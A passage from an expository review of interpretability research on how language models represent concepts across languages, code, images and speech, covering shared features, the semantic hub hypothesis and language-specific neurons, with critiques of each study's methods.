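To test whether the model uses these features, Brinkmann and colleagues had Llama translate short sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while they set a single feature to a multiple of its highest normal value. Changing one feature was often enough to turn the present tense into the past or a masculine pronoun into a feminine one, and other grammatical properties rarely changed. To check each result, the researchers ran the finished translation through the model again without any intervention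 and applied the original classifiers, so a change counted only if it appeared in the text. For some concepts, one feature was not enough. Some features that strongly affected a classifier had little effect on the model's writing, and on more natural text the researchers had to tune the strength of the intervention for each concept and language.

In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared the circuits for two grammatical tasks in English and Chinese and found evidence of a common circuit. They included monolingual models, which have no parameters in common, so any match between those models can only be in the circuit's design. Brinkmann and colleagues found a stronger kind of sharing, in which one model uses the same directions for several languages.

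### Training mixtures with and without English

Researchers can't vary the amount of English in the training data of Haiku or Llama, so they can't use those models to test whether shared features depend on English. For *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained their own models. Four have 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and were trained on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text, depending on the model, and the other languages shared the rest equally. Another 12-layer model was trained on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English. The researchers also trained four 4-layer models on translated children's stories, and included Llama 3.2 1B for comparison. They trained the tokenizer for their own models on equal amounts of text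 in all five languages.

They trained a CLT on each model and measured how evenly each feature's activity is spread over the languages:

$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f)$$

Here $p_l(f)$ is the share of sequences activating feature *f* that are in language *l*. A feature active in only one language scores 0, and one equally active in all five scores 1. A feature split equally between two languages scores 0.43, and one split 90% to 10% scores 0.20. The average for a layer gives more weight to features that activate often.

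In the 12-layer models, the average was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the output, whatever the share of English. The model without English had the same curve, which peaked at layers 5 and 6. In the 4-layer models, all layers had similar scores.

The model trained without English shows that English is unnecessary for this pattern. Harrasse and colleagues also conclude that the shared space is a fundamental property of the architecture, but this result doesn't isolate the architecture as the cause, because all the models learned from several languages at once and the shallow ones lack the pattern. The score doesn't measure whether the shared features lie closest to English tokens, and Harrasse and colleagues accept that models trained mostly on English may still lean towards English. The score also doesn't require a feature to activate on translations. A feature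 for commas would score close to 1, but it would cancel out in Lindsey's comparison with unrelated paragraphs.

Attribution graphs for individual prompts help with this last problem. When the prompt was "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four" or its translation, the middle of the graph contained groups of features common to all five languages. When the next word was a preposition, as in "It was a piece", the groups were mostly language-specific. This agrees with the difference Schut and colleagues found between nouns and grammatical words using the logit lens. It is also compatible with the shared grammatical features in Llama and Aya, since a model can represent "plural" or "past" the same way across many languages and still need separate mechanisms to choose between "of" and "de".

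In the last layers, a few features activate on 50% to 100% of the tokens in one language. Their information about the language comes largely from features in the early layers and from the token embeddings. When Harrasse and colleagues set one language's late features to zero and added those of another, the correct word in the second language ranked much higher among the model's predictions, but moving it to first place usually took further changes. The dominant language had fewer of these features than the others, which fits the idea that English, as the default, needs less explicit marking.

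They also report that 77% to 84% of the features specific to another language are specific to English too. This is hard to interpret, because they count a feature as specific to a language only if at least half of the sequences that activate it come from that language. A feature can meet this condition for two languages only if each supplies exactly half of the sequences, so the reported overlaps must come from some other calculation.

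### Weaker performance outside English

If the middle layers are shared, the reason models do worse in Arabic than in English must lie elsewhere. Harrasse and colleagues trained copies of a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German, adapted the CLT to each copy, and found that features in the late layers changed most. They infer that the original model's late features for each language were too weak, and that these features were too weakly connected to the shared middle layers. But further training on Arabic text would probably change the parts that produce Arabic words even if they had not been weak, so the location of the changes is only indirect evidence of what was wrong before.

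A prompt about the opposite of "men" provides more direct evidence. In the model with 90% English, a group of features that relates men and women contributes to the English answer but is missing from the Arabic graph. It appears in Arabic once the share of English falls to 50%. Where a model fails, features that copy "men" from the prompt tend to have the stronger effect on the output. Harrasse and colleagues tried a range of strengths up to 30 and could correct the errors by strengthening the features that relate men and women and weakening those that copy "men". But adding features that promote "women" could produce the right answer even if their absence had not caused the error. The missing group is part of the reasoning and not just of the choice of output words, so Harrasse and colleagues count weak groups of middle-layer features among the causes of the gap.

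Tokenization is another proposed cause. Even with the balanced tokenizer, Arabic words average 1.97 tokens and English words 1.53. For example, "al-radar" (the radar) is split into "al-r", "ad" and "ar", which the first few layers have to reassemble. Languages whose words were split into more tokens tended to have weaker connections from the token embeddings to the features needed for the answer (correlation −0.82). With only five languages, though, this correlation can't separate the effect of tokenization from that of other differences between Arabic and English. *Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations*, a study of Gemma 2 2B, also attributes weaker results in Arabic to fragmented words and sparse feature activation.

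Sun and colleagues attribute the problem to attention, as in the Anna Faris example. They retrained only the 40 most critical attention heads, using 2,000 Japanese questions. Average accuracy over eight languages rose from 15.3% to 18.6%, and accuracy in Japanese doubled to 20.3%. They conclude that the knowledge is present but the model fails to retrieve it. Accuracy in English also rose, from 23.0% to 27.4%, so the training did more than close a gap between languages. The model still answered most questions incorrectly in every language, so some knowledge may also be missing.

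### Studies that find sharing in earlier layers

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) applies SAEs to the feed-forward outputs of Llama 3.2 1B, with about 131,000 features at each of 16 layers. Its method, SAE-LAPE, measures how often each feature activates in 15 languages. It considers only features that activate on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the texts of some language. It assigns a feature to every language in which the feature activates at least half as often as in its most active language. For example, a feature that activates on 60% of French tokens is shared with Spanish if it activates on 31% of Spanish tokens, but is specific to French if it activates on 29%.

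This procedure found 540 features specific to a single language among about two million, mostly in the middle to late layers. Features shared by two to eight languages had a similar distribution, but those shared by nine to 15 were concentrated in the early to middle layers. The language-specific features in Gemma 2 were also mostly in later layers. (Adding such features during generation can shift the output towards their language.)

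*Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations* reports that shared features dominate the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, and that the middle layers contain both shared and language-specific features. It also finds language-specific features for all five languages studied, which it presents as contrary to an English bias. However, this finding is compatible with an English bias, because a model can have many features specific to French and still have shared features that lie closest to English tokens.

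Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, dropped the assumption that a concept is a direction. They collected 100,000 hidden states per model and grouped those that lie close together, which allows a concept to have a curved or irregular shape. The groups came from English and Mandarin text combined. They then ran 5,000 pairs of translated sentences through each model and calculated how each sentence's tokens are distributed over the groups. The shared mass of a pair is

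$$M = \sum_c \min\left(p_{\mathrm{en},c},\; p_{\mathrm{zh},c}\right)$$

where $p_{\mathrm{en},c}$ and $p_{\mathrm{zh},c}$ are the proportions in group *c*. It is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no group in common. For the baseline, they shuffled the Mandarin sentences so that each English sentence had an unrelated partner.

| Model | Shared mass, translations | Shared mass, shuffled | Average difference | Layer with the largest difference |
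|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.001 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.024 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.245 | 0.196 | 0.049 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.244 | 0.201 | 0.043 | 8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.039 | 10 |

GPT-2, trained mainly on English, showed practically no sharing, and the Qwen models showed the most. In every Llama and Qwen model, the difference in overlap between translations and unrelated sentences peaked in the first quarter of the network. Most of the overlap has nothing to do with meaning, since even in Qwen3-32B, unrelated sentences overlap 86% as much as translations do. Specht and colleagues used a language model to label the shared groups, and among those it could label, shared meaning was prominent in the early layers. Much of the difference remained unlabelled, and Specht and colleagues suggest that shared punctuation and sentence structure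 may account for part of it.

### The effect of the dictionary and the threshold

| Study | What the dictionary describes | Criterion for sharing | Layers with most sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | feed-forward computations | more overlap between translations than between unrelated texts | middle |
| Harrasse and colleagues | feed-forward computations | similar activity in five languages | middle |
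| Andrylie and colleagues | feed-forward outputs | frequent activity in at least nine of 15 languages | early to middle |
| Specht and colleagues | groups of hidden states | more common groups for translations than for shuffled pairs | early |

Specht and colleagues group states by distance, so differences between languages affect their method even when a sparse dictionary could separate them out. In the toy example from earlier, "dog" is (4, 0, 1), "cat" is (4, 0, −1) and "chien" is (0, 4, 1). The distance from "dog" to "cat" is 2, and from "dog" to "chien" about 5.7. The method therefore puts the two English words together, and the shared mass of "dog" and "chien" is 0. A sparse dictionary could have one feature for the third coordinate, active on both "dog" and "chien", and separate features for the two languages. It would then show a fully shared concept where grouping shows no sharing.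 If the language component is large in the middle layers, grouping could miss much of the sharing there. The groups also cover only about 40% of tokens in later layers, compared with about 65% in early ones.

Frequency thresholds can exclude individual concepts. A group needs at least 50 of the 100,000 sampled tokens, and "flower" probably occurs less often than that in ordinary text. SAE-LAPE requires a feature to be active on more than 10% of tokens, which excludes almost any individual concept. Its shared features are more likely to represent punctuation, common grammatical patterns or general properties of text, so their presence in early layers is compatible with shared concepts in the middle layers.

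In the earliest layers, the results also depend on the choice of examples. Harrasse and colleagues calculated their score both from the 100 sequences that activate a feature most strongly and from a large general sample. Both versions followed the same overall trend, but the score from the strongest activations was lower, particularly in the first layers. Many features there respond strongly to a single token from one language and weakly to unrelated tokens from others. These features look shared only if weak activations are counted, which may be why the Gemma 2 2B study disagrees with Harrasse and colleagues about early layers.

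Dictionary size can also affect the result. If a model's state for a French flower is exactly the sum of a flower direction and a French direction, a dictionary can describe it with two active features or with one feature for "flower in French". The penalty on active features favours the single feature if the dictionary has room for it. For 10,000 concepts in five languages, combined features would need 50,000 entries, while separate ones need only 10,005. A large dictionary may therefore contain many language-specific features even when the model keeps concept and language apart. The language of the training text also matters. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their SAEs mostly on English and checked that they also reconstruct other languages well, but such training puts little pressure on a dictionary to learn features found only in Turkish. Counts of shared features would not include any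 features the dictionary lacks.

The layers where a sparse dictionary finds a concept also depend on which activations it is trained to reconstruct. An SAE on the residual stream can detect a concept at every layer through which the stream carries it. An SAE on feed-forward outputs detects the concept only where a layer writes it, and a CLT assigns it to the layer where its feature reads the stream. If layer 5 writes a concept and the stream carries it to layer 20, one method could count it as early and another as present from layer 5 to layer 20.

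These choices could account for most of the disagreement about the early layers, but not for why Qwen shows more sharing than GPT-2, since Specht and colleagues used the same settings for both. The finding that late layers are language-specific is also fairly secure, because Lindsey, Harrasse and Andrylie all reached it with different dictionaries and criteria. Llama 3.2 1B would be a good model for testing the rest, because it already has an SAE with about 131,000 features per layer and a CLT with roughly 8,000. Applying every criterion to both dictionaries would separate the effect of the threshold from that of the dictionary.

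## One shared space for languages, code, arithmetic, images and speech

If a model uses the same features for "flower" and 花, it might also use them for a photograph of a flower. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that a model represents inputs with similar meanings close together in its middle layers, whether they are text, code, sums, images or sounds, and that this shared space can be partly read through the model's dominant training language, usually English.

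### Two conditions for a semantic hub

The name comes from the hub-and-spoke account of human memory that Patterson and colleagues published in 2007. In this account, separate brain areas handle sights, sounds and other kinds of input, and a hub in the anterior temporal lobe combines them into concepts. According to *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026), the clinical evidence comes from semantic dementia, a disease in which damage centres on the anterior temporal lobe and patients lose knowledge of concepts across all modalities. Neuroscientists still debate whether the brain has one unified hub.

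For language models, Wu and colleagues state two conditions. The first is

$$\mathrm{sim}(m(x),\, m(y)) > \mathrm{sim}(m(x),\, m(u))$$

Here *m(x)* is the hidden state for an input *x* at some layer, *y* is an input of another kind with the same meaning (such as the caption of an image), and *u* is an unrelated input of the same kind as *y*. The second condition uses the logit lens probability *p*:

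$$p(t_{\text{dominant}} \mid m(x)) > p(t_{\text{input}} \mid m(x))$$

The two tokens are equivalent continuations of *x*, one in the dominant training language and the other in the input's own language or notation.

The first condition would fail if a model kept each kind of input in a subspace perpendicular to the others, because matching and unrelated pairs would be equally dissimilar. The second would fail if a model trained mainly on Chinese still favoured English tokens. But the first condition is easy to meet. In the toy example, "dog" has a cosine of 1/17 with "chien" and −1/17 with the French word for "cat", so the condition holds even though the English and French vectors are almost perpendicular. A test closer to the evidence from patients would remove the directions that several kinds of input share and check whether the model gets worse at all those kinds of input. Wu and colleagues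 instead inserted directions to see whether the output changed.

### Sentences, sums and programs

The language tests used 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3, BLOOM and Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese. The models' representations of a sentence and its translation were more similar than those of unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. Wu and colleagues then ran Llama-3 on 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia passages. Between layers 17 and 31, the logit lens gave the English translation of the next word a higher probability than the Chinese word. The bias toward English that Wendler and colleagues found on single-word tasks therefore also appears on ordinary text.

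Baichuan-2 showed the reverse pattern. When it processed English, its middle layers were closer to Chinese tokens, so the dominant language depends on the training data. BLOOM, whose training mixture is more balanced, had no clear dominant language in its middle layers, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning. It still represented translations similarly, so a model can meet the first condition without the second.

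For arithmetic, Wu and colleagues compared expressions such as "5+3" and "five plus three". High similarity between these exact translations is unsurprising because the embeddings of "5" and "five" are already close, so they also compared 13,293 pairs with the same value but different numbers, such as "5+3" and "two plus six". These were more similar than pairs with different values. However, the second number always had a single digit, so the first numbers of two sums with the same value can differ by at most 8, while those in pairs with different values often differ by much more. Similar operands could therefore explain part of the result. The second condition was not clearly met either, since the numeral and the English number word had similar probabilities until about layer 25, after which the numeral dominated.

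The code experiments used Llama-2 on MBPP, a collection of short Python programs. At 6,923 commas inside lists, "and" was more probable in the middle layers than the token that came next, and more probable than "or" or "not". But "and" often follows a comma in English training text, so the result may reflect that pattern rather than a representation of lists. Commas elsewhere in a program would be a useful comparison.

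A second test used 540 function arguments. For example, a program might call Python's `range(start, end)` as `range(0, n)`. Before the first argument, the representations in the early and middle layers were closer to the argument's name ("start") than to the expression in the program ("0"). This is better evidence because the name describes what the argument is for. But if the function was defined in the same program, the model could have copied the name from the definition.

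The most careful control concerned formal semantics, a notation that records who did what to whom. The structure for "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" marks Eleanor as the agent and Evelyn as the recipient. A sentence and its structure share many words, which alone could make them similar. Wu and colleagues therefore took 2,233 sentences with two names and swapped the names in the structure, which makes its meaning wrong but keeps the same words. The correct structure was still more similar to the sentence than the swapped one, even after they shuffled its parts. BLOOM, however, did little better than chance.

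They also used the logit lens on names whose role they knew. In Llama-3, "agent" was almost always the most probable role, whatever the name's actual role. The correct role ranked first only after they subtracted each role's average probability. Llama-2 did not show this pattern at all.

### Images and sounds

LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B process an image as a sequence of patches, each with its own position and hidden state. For 1,000 photographs, an image's hidden states were more similar to those of its own caption than to those of an unrelated caption. At the level of patches, the logit lens gave nouns from the image's own caption more probability than nouns from an unrelated caption in both models. On plain red, green, blue and black images, the colour's English name was the nearest token in the entire vocabulary for just over 20% of LLaVA's patches at best. When LLaVA processed photographs,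 the name of the object in a patch was much more probable than the name of a random object. In Chameleon, the correct name was more probable at only one middle layer, and the difference was not statistically significant.

For audio, Wu and colleagues used SALMONN, a language model with added audio encoders, and 1,000 ten-second clips with labels such as "duck quacking". In the intermediate layers, a clip's representation was closer to that of its own label than to that of another clip's label. The words of the correct label were also more probable under the logit lens.

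### Changing the output with English words

The similarity between hidden states could be a by-product of training that has no effect on later layers. To test this, Wu and colleagues used vectors derived from English words to alter the hidden states of other kinds of input. They replaced the hidden states of images with these vectors and added the vectors to the hidden states of the other inputs.

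| Input | Model | English vector | Intended change | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sums such as "4=1+3" | Llama-2 and Llama-3 | "two" minus "three" | "4=1+2+1" | over 90% of 846 sums at best |
| calls of the form `range(end)` | Llama-2 | "start" minus "end" | `range(0, end)` | up to 67% of 159 calls |
| images with two colours | Chameleon-7B | a new colour's name minus the old one's | name the new colour and the unaltered one | over 80% of 48 cases at best |
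| animal sounds | SALMONN | another animal's name minus the original's | a different answer to "Is this animal a mammal?" | the probability of "yes" moves as intended |

They also steered the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text with the difference between the hidden states for "Good" and "Bad". In Llama-3, the English words were about as effective as their translations into the language of the text. When Llama-2 was steered to make Spanish text more negative, "Bueno" and "Malo" barely changed the average sentiment score (from 0.144 to 0.143), whereas the English pair lowered it to 0.097.

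The image experiment altered only one of the two colours and counted a trial only if the model also named the other colour correctly. This controls for the possibility that inserting "blue" anywhere makes the model more likely to write "blue". The mammal question also controls for this kind of effect, because its answer is "yes" or "no" rather than an animal's name.

These results show that later layers respond to English directions at positions that hold code, images or sound, but not that the model's own states for those inputs use the same directions. A model that can process the word "blue" anywhere in a sentence may also be able to do so where an image patch should be. In Chameleon, for example, the intervention worked in over 80% of cases at best, but the model's own states for image patches matched English words only loosely. They favoured nouns from the right caption but showed almost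 no preference for the name of the object in the patch.

Wu and colleagues also take the added "+1" in the arithmetic experiment as a sign that the intervention changed the model's reasoning. But once the model has written "4=1+2", that text is part of its input, so the model could add "+1" just to make the equation true. The experiment also reveals little about the middle layers, because Wu and colleagues inserted the vectors at layer 25 of Llama-3 and layer 30 of Llama-2, close to the end of these 32-layer models.

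### What an adapter already accounts for

LLaVA and SALMONN connect an image or audio encoder to an existing language model through an adapter, a small network that turns the encoder's output into vectors the language model can take as input. Wu and colleagues emphasise that nobody explicitly trained these models to represent images and captions similarly, but the training does reward similarity indirectly. If only the adapter can change, it has to produce vectors that the language model's fixed layers can turn into the right caption, and vectors resembling those of text are an obvious solution.

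In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement with three language models and three image encoders, training only the adapter. They ran about three million image descriptions through each language model and stored hidden states from several layers. For each image patch, they found the five most similar stored states. A patch might match the word "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". GPT-5 judged whether any of the five words fitted the image. Averaged over these nine combinations, six existing models and all the layers studied, 68% of patches had a fitting word, compared with 24% when the words came from the logit lens.

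Patches were already interpretable at the language model's input and changed very little from layer to layer. Even at the input, they were typically closest to text states from the middle of the network, around layers 8 to 16. The adapter had therefore done most of the conversion before the first layer, so convergence inside LLaVA is much less surprising than convergence between English and Chinese, which the model's own layers have to produce.

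But the adapter cannot be the whole explanation. A purely linear adapter gave similar results, and so did DINOv2, an image encoder trained without any text. Something in the structure of the images must already match the language model's space fairly well. (Whether separately trained models converge on a common structure is a related question.)

### Shared meaning or association

Whether an image patch can be read as a word at a given layer depends on the method used to read it. In *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the logit lens finds "plate", "white" and "round" on patches of a white plate only from the middle layers onwards. Krojer and colleagues found suitable words from the start because they compared patches with the network's internal representations of text instead of with output tokens. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that in late layers (26 to 28), the logit lens often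 produces commas and articles for image patches. When a component common to text is removed, the same patches produce words such as "bench" and "refrigerator". The absence of a readable word is therefore weak evidence that a patch has no meaning in the shared space.

A readable word from the logit lens is also inconclusive, because it can be what the model expects to come next instead of what the patch represents. When Krojer and colleagues used an image containing the written word "couch", the logit lens returned "potato", presumably because of the phrase "couch potato", while their own method returned "couch". The "and" after commas in Python may be another example.

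The 68% figure also includes words that the judge found only conceptually related to the patch, or that described something elsewhere in the image. All the stored text described images, so even an arbitrary match would usually name something visible. Comparing the patches of one image with the words found for another would show how often words match by chance. Krojer and colleagues have not tested whether these interpretations affect what the model writes.

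### Models trained on images and text from the start

Chameleon was trained from scratch rather than built on an existing language model. As *MoMa* (2024) describes, it turns each image into 1,024 tokens, drawn from 8,192 image codes in the same vocabulary as its text tokens, and learns to predict both kinds. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compared Chameleon and Emu3, another model of this type, with models built on existing language models.

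Serra and colleagues found that the median cosine similarity between image and text hidden states stayed below 0.10 at every layer of Chameleon but rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 in their version of LLaVA. When they grouped hidden states by proximity, every group in Chameleon and Emu3 contained only image states or only text states, whereas the groups in LLaVA became mixed in later layers.

This result and Wu and colleagues' finding that Chameleon-7B meets the first condition can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Nearly perpendicular states can still meet that condition, as in the toy example. Serra and colleagues might also have found more similarity if they had subtracted the average image state from the image states and the average text state from the text states. Still, "shared space" is a misleading description of a model whose image and text states never mix.

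The two types of model also differ in how information passes from image to text. Serra and colleagues blocked the text positions from attending either to the marker that closes the image or to the image positions before it, and measured the quality of the captions on MS-COCO, a standard set of photographs:

| Model | Intact | Closing marker blocked | Image positions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
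| Emu3 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

Chameleon concentrates much of an image's meaning at a single marker position, while LLaVA leaves it spread over the image patches. In about 90% of cases, copying the marker's hidden state from an image of one animal to an image of another changed which of the two animals Chameleon favoured. This shows where the meaning is held, but not that it has the same form as in text, because the copied state came from another image. Copying a state from a written description would test that directly.

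Serra and colleagues suggest three causes for the separation: training from scratch on both kinds of data, having to produce images as well as text, and image codes that capture local visual detail more than meaning. Chameleon and Emu3 have all three, so the comparison can't show which are responsible. Together with the adapter results, the comparison suggests that convergence between images and text depends heavily on how developers build the model.

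### Speech that becomes text

Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, could vary the training themselves. Their models represent speech as discrete units and learn to predict the next unit or text token. In interleaved training, a sentence switches between speech and text. For example, "the monkey climbed" might be text and the next words speech. The models are never explicitly trained to transcribe speech.

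Because speech units and text tokens share one vocabulary, the logit lens can compare them directly. In a model based on Llama 3.2 3B, speech units were most probable in the first layers and in layers 26 to 28, while text tokens were most probable in the layers between. The second condition predicts this pattern, with text as the dominant kind of data. For 62% of words, the written form of the current word was among the ten most probable tokens at some layer, well above the rate for other words of similar frequency. After the spoken prompt "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the middle layers favoured "London", which was not in the recording.

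The result depended on both earlier text training and interleaving:

| Starting point | Training data | Current word recovered |
|---|---|---|
| text-trained Llama | speech, text and interleaved (one third) | 48.8% |
| text-trained Llama | speech and text, not interleaved | 3.8% |
| random parameters | speech, text and interleaved (one third) | 2.2% |

A model that starts from random parameters has also seen much less text in total, so the comparison doesn't prove that text has to come first. More interleaved data doesn't always help either, since recovery fell to 2.7% when it made up five sixths of the training tokens.

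Some errors suggest that the middle layers represent words by sound before meaning. The lens showed "pack" partway through "Pakistan", and "line" for "lime". A hub for concepts would be more likely to produce "lemon" for "lime". The early processing therefore resembles transcription, although the "London" example shows that the model also predicts content. Models with better recovery also did better on spoken factual questions (rank correlation 0.70), but Sternberg and colleagues say they have not tested whether the models use the transcription.

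### Pivot languages in code models

Programs need no adapter, since code models learn from code and English text together. Researchers have asked whether one programming language acts as a pivot for the others, as English may do for human languages. Earlier comparisons of hidden states suggested C-like languages or Go, while studies of behaviour suggested Python, which models often produce when asked for another language. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy re-examined the question in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026). They tested StarEncoder, CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 7,735 correct solutions to programming problems, written in 11 programming languages, and on the problems' English descriptions.

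Diera and colleagues found two distortions in the usual cosine comparisons. Because of anisotropy, even unrelated programs had an average cosine of at least 0.74 at every layer of every model. Program length also varied by language, from an average of 279 characters in Python to 1,705 in Rust. At one layer of Qwen2.5-Coder, a language's apparent closeness to English closely tracked the average length of its programs (absolute rank correlation 0.96). They therefore subtracted the average hidden state and kept only programs of 200 to 800 characters.

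With these controls, no language was close to all the others. Python and Ruby were neighbours in all three models, while C and C++ were close in two and less so in CodeLlama. However, the method makes it almost impossible to find a language close to all the others. Suppose three languages have average states at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. Subtracting the overall average moves them to −1, 0 and 1, so the central language is at zero and has no direction to compare. More generally, the centred averages, weighted by the number of programs, add up to zero, so no language can have a positive cosine with every other.

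A second test avoids this problem. Diera and colleagues rotated the states of two languages into the space of a third, the candidate pivot, and checked how well a program could then be matched with its counterpart among 100 candidates. They ranked the pivots on each task, with 1 as the best rank:

| Task | Best pivots (average rank) | Python's average rank |
|---|---|---|
| code to code | PHP (4.36), C++ (4.39), JavaScript (4.43) | 5.90 |
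| English to code | Ruby (2.43), Python (3.23), JavaScript (4.31) | 3.23 |

The leading code-to-code pivots differed too little to single one out, and their order changed with the number of dimensions kept. Ruby and Python led the English-to-code task at every setting. Absolute performance was modest, with an average reciprocal rank for the correct program of about 0.2 for code to code and at most 0.14 for English to code. Random guessing would give about 0.05.

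With these controls, the evidence no longer supports the claim that C-like languages or Go form the centre of code representations. Python still stands out, but only for its closeness to English. Shared words don't fully explain this closeness, since Java programs share the most tokens with the English descriptions but are among the furthest from them in the models' representations. With both controls in place, solutions to the same problem in different languages were still more similar than solutions to different problems, most clearly in the middle to late layers, which supports the general finding of shared meaning.

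Diera and colleagues did not retest the claim that code models work through English, and they consider their results compatible with a semantic hub. They chose the pivot spaces and fitted the rotations themselves, so a good score for PHP does not mean that a model translating Java into Rust passes through a PHP-like representation.

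## How the model settles on an output language in the later layers

By the middle layers, a model translating "fleur" into Chinese may represent the concept in a form that would work equally well for an answer in Italian. The model uses the same unembedding matrix for every language, so to favour 花, the last hidden state needs a larger dot product with the unembedding vector for 花 than with those for "flower" and "fiore". In the earlier example, a language component of 0.05 makes 花 about 60 times as probable as "flower", although it accounts for only 0.25% of the state's squared length. The last layers could therefore set the output language and leave almost everything else in the hidden state unchanged.

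It is hard to test whether the hidden state carries the language component through the middle layers or attention retrieves it from the prompt later, because overwriting the language in one hidden state leaves the prompt unchanged.

### Neurons that respond to one language

Two 2024 studies looked for feed-forward neurons that respond to a particular language. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) ran Wikipedia text in seven languages through Llama-2 and recorded how often each neuron was active in each language. They calculated the entropy of these frequencies, much as Harrasse and colleagues later did for features, and selected neurons from the lowest 1%, leaving out those that were rarely active. In the 70B model, this gave about 23,000 neurons. The second layer alone had about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 had only about 100 each, and the last four layers had more than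 1,000 each. English had 836 neurons, while each of the other languages had about 5,000 to 6,000, an imbalance like the one Harrasse and colleagues found among late features.

When Tang and colleagues set the Chinese neurons to zero, GPT-4's average rating of the model's Chinese answers fell from 4.30 to 2.46 out of 10. Its rating of the French answers fell less, from 4.19 to 3.56. Because Llama-2 often replies in English to questions in other languages, they also tried raising the Indonesian neurons to their average activation on Indonesian text. This increased the share of Indonesian questions answered in Indonesian from 40% to 99%.

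Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, scored each neuron by how well its activation separates one language from five others. For each language they kept 2,000 neurons, half more active on that language and half less active, and again found most of them in the first and last few layers. They then fixed these neurons at their typical values for a language while prompting Llama-2-7B to translate English sentences "into a target language", without naming the language. Fixing the German neurons raised the share of German output from 0% to 66%, and fixing the Chinese neurons raised Chinese output from 1% to 76%.

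When the prompt said "into German" instead, the Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese neurons had almost no effect, and at most 3% of the output was in their language. Kojima and colleagues suggest that naming German activates the German neurons, which offset the others. Attention could also restore the information about the output language in layers after the intervention. The one exception was when the prompt asked for Japanese and the Chinese neurons switched 96% of the output to Chinese. Chinese and Japanese share many characters, and in this model they also share more neurons than other pairs.

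Both studies changed early and late neurons together, so they can't isolate the contribution of the last layers. Tezuka and Inoue's Type-2 transfer neurons come only from the later layers, so they are better evidence on this point. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) used the logit lens and found that the output language emerges mainly in the final layers. It also reports that suppressing the dominant language makes a model fall back on the next most probable one.

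### Four donors for a failed translation

None of these experiments compares when the output language appears in the layers with when the content appears. Qian and Scherrer designed one that does, using sentences available in many languages. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. For example, Gemma-3-4B may translate a sentence well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into English. Both runs have the same content and differ only in language.

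The researchers collected 22 pairs of translation directions, each with a good direction and a bad one. Each prompt has five example translations and ends with the name of the target language and a colon. The researchers patched the state at this last position from the good direction into the bad one, one layer at a time. In seven pairs, both directions have the same target language, so a patch can improve the content but cannot switch the language. In nine, the source is the same but the targets differ, as with English into Nynorsk (one of the two written forms of Norwegian) and English into Swedish. In the other six, both source and target differ.

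A successful patch could have supplied the content, the output language or both. Qian and Scherrer therefore used four donors, meaning four sources for the new state:

| Donor | New state in the failing run | Content it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| matched | the state from the good run on the same sentence | the right content |
| shuffled | the state from a good run on another sentence | the wrong content |
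| mean | the average over all good runs, rescaled to normal length | no particular content |
| mean difference | the original state plus the average good state minus the average bad state | no particular content |

All four supply the target language of the good direction. If they work equally well at some layer, the improvement comes from the language or from something else that all good runs share. If only the matched donor works, the improvement comes from the content. The mean difference adds the same vector to every sentence's state, so it also tests whether a single direction is enough.

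### English at layer 16 and content at layer 17

The language switch was clearest in the six pairs whose good direction translates into English and whose bad direction translates into another language. Qian and Scherrer compared the patched output with the correct English translation using chrF++, which measures overlap in characters and words on a scale of 0 to 100. In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, patching had little effect before layer 15. Between layers 15 and 16, the improvement rose from 8.0 to 28.5 points with the matched donor and from 7.8 to 28.5 with the shuffled donor. The other two donors worked at least as well. Between 68% and 94% of the outputs were in English, depending on the pair.

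The shuffled donor succeeds even though its state comes from a different sentence, evidently because the state copied at layer 16 contains little information about that sentence. The remaining layers take the content from the prompt they are processing and express it in English, much as Llama-2 answered "limone" when a copied state specified Italian but not yet the concept.

The donor's sentence began to matter one layer later, at layer 17. For the pairs with the same target language, patching there improved the translation by 1.79 points with the matched donor and worsened it by 2.35 points with the shuffled one. These changes are small, but they are in the directions we would expect if the state now contains the sentence's content. Qian and Scherrer found further evidence for this by using an SAE to remove from the matched state the features that were active on only some of the sentences.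 Removing them improved the result by 4.60 points at layer 16, but worsened it by 3.58 points at layer 17 and by 18.48 points at layer 28.

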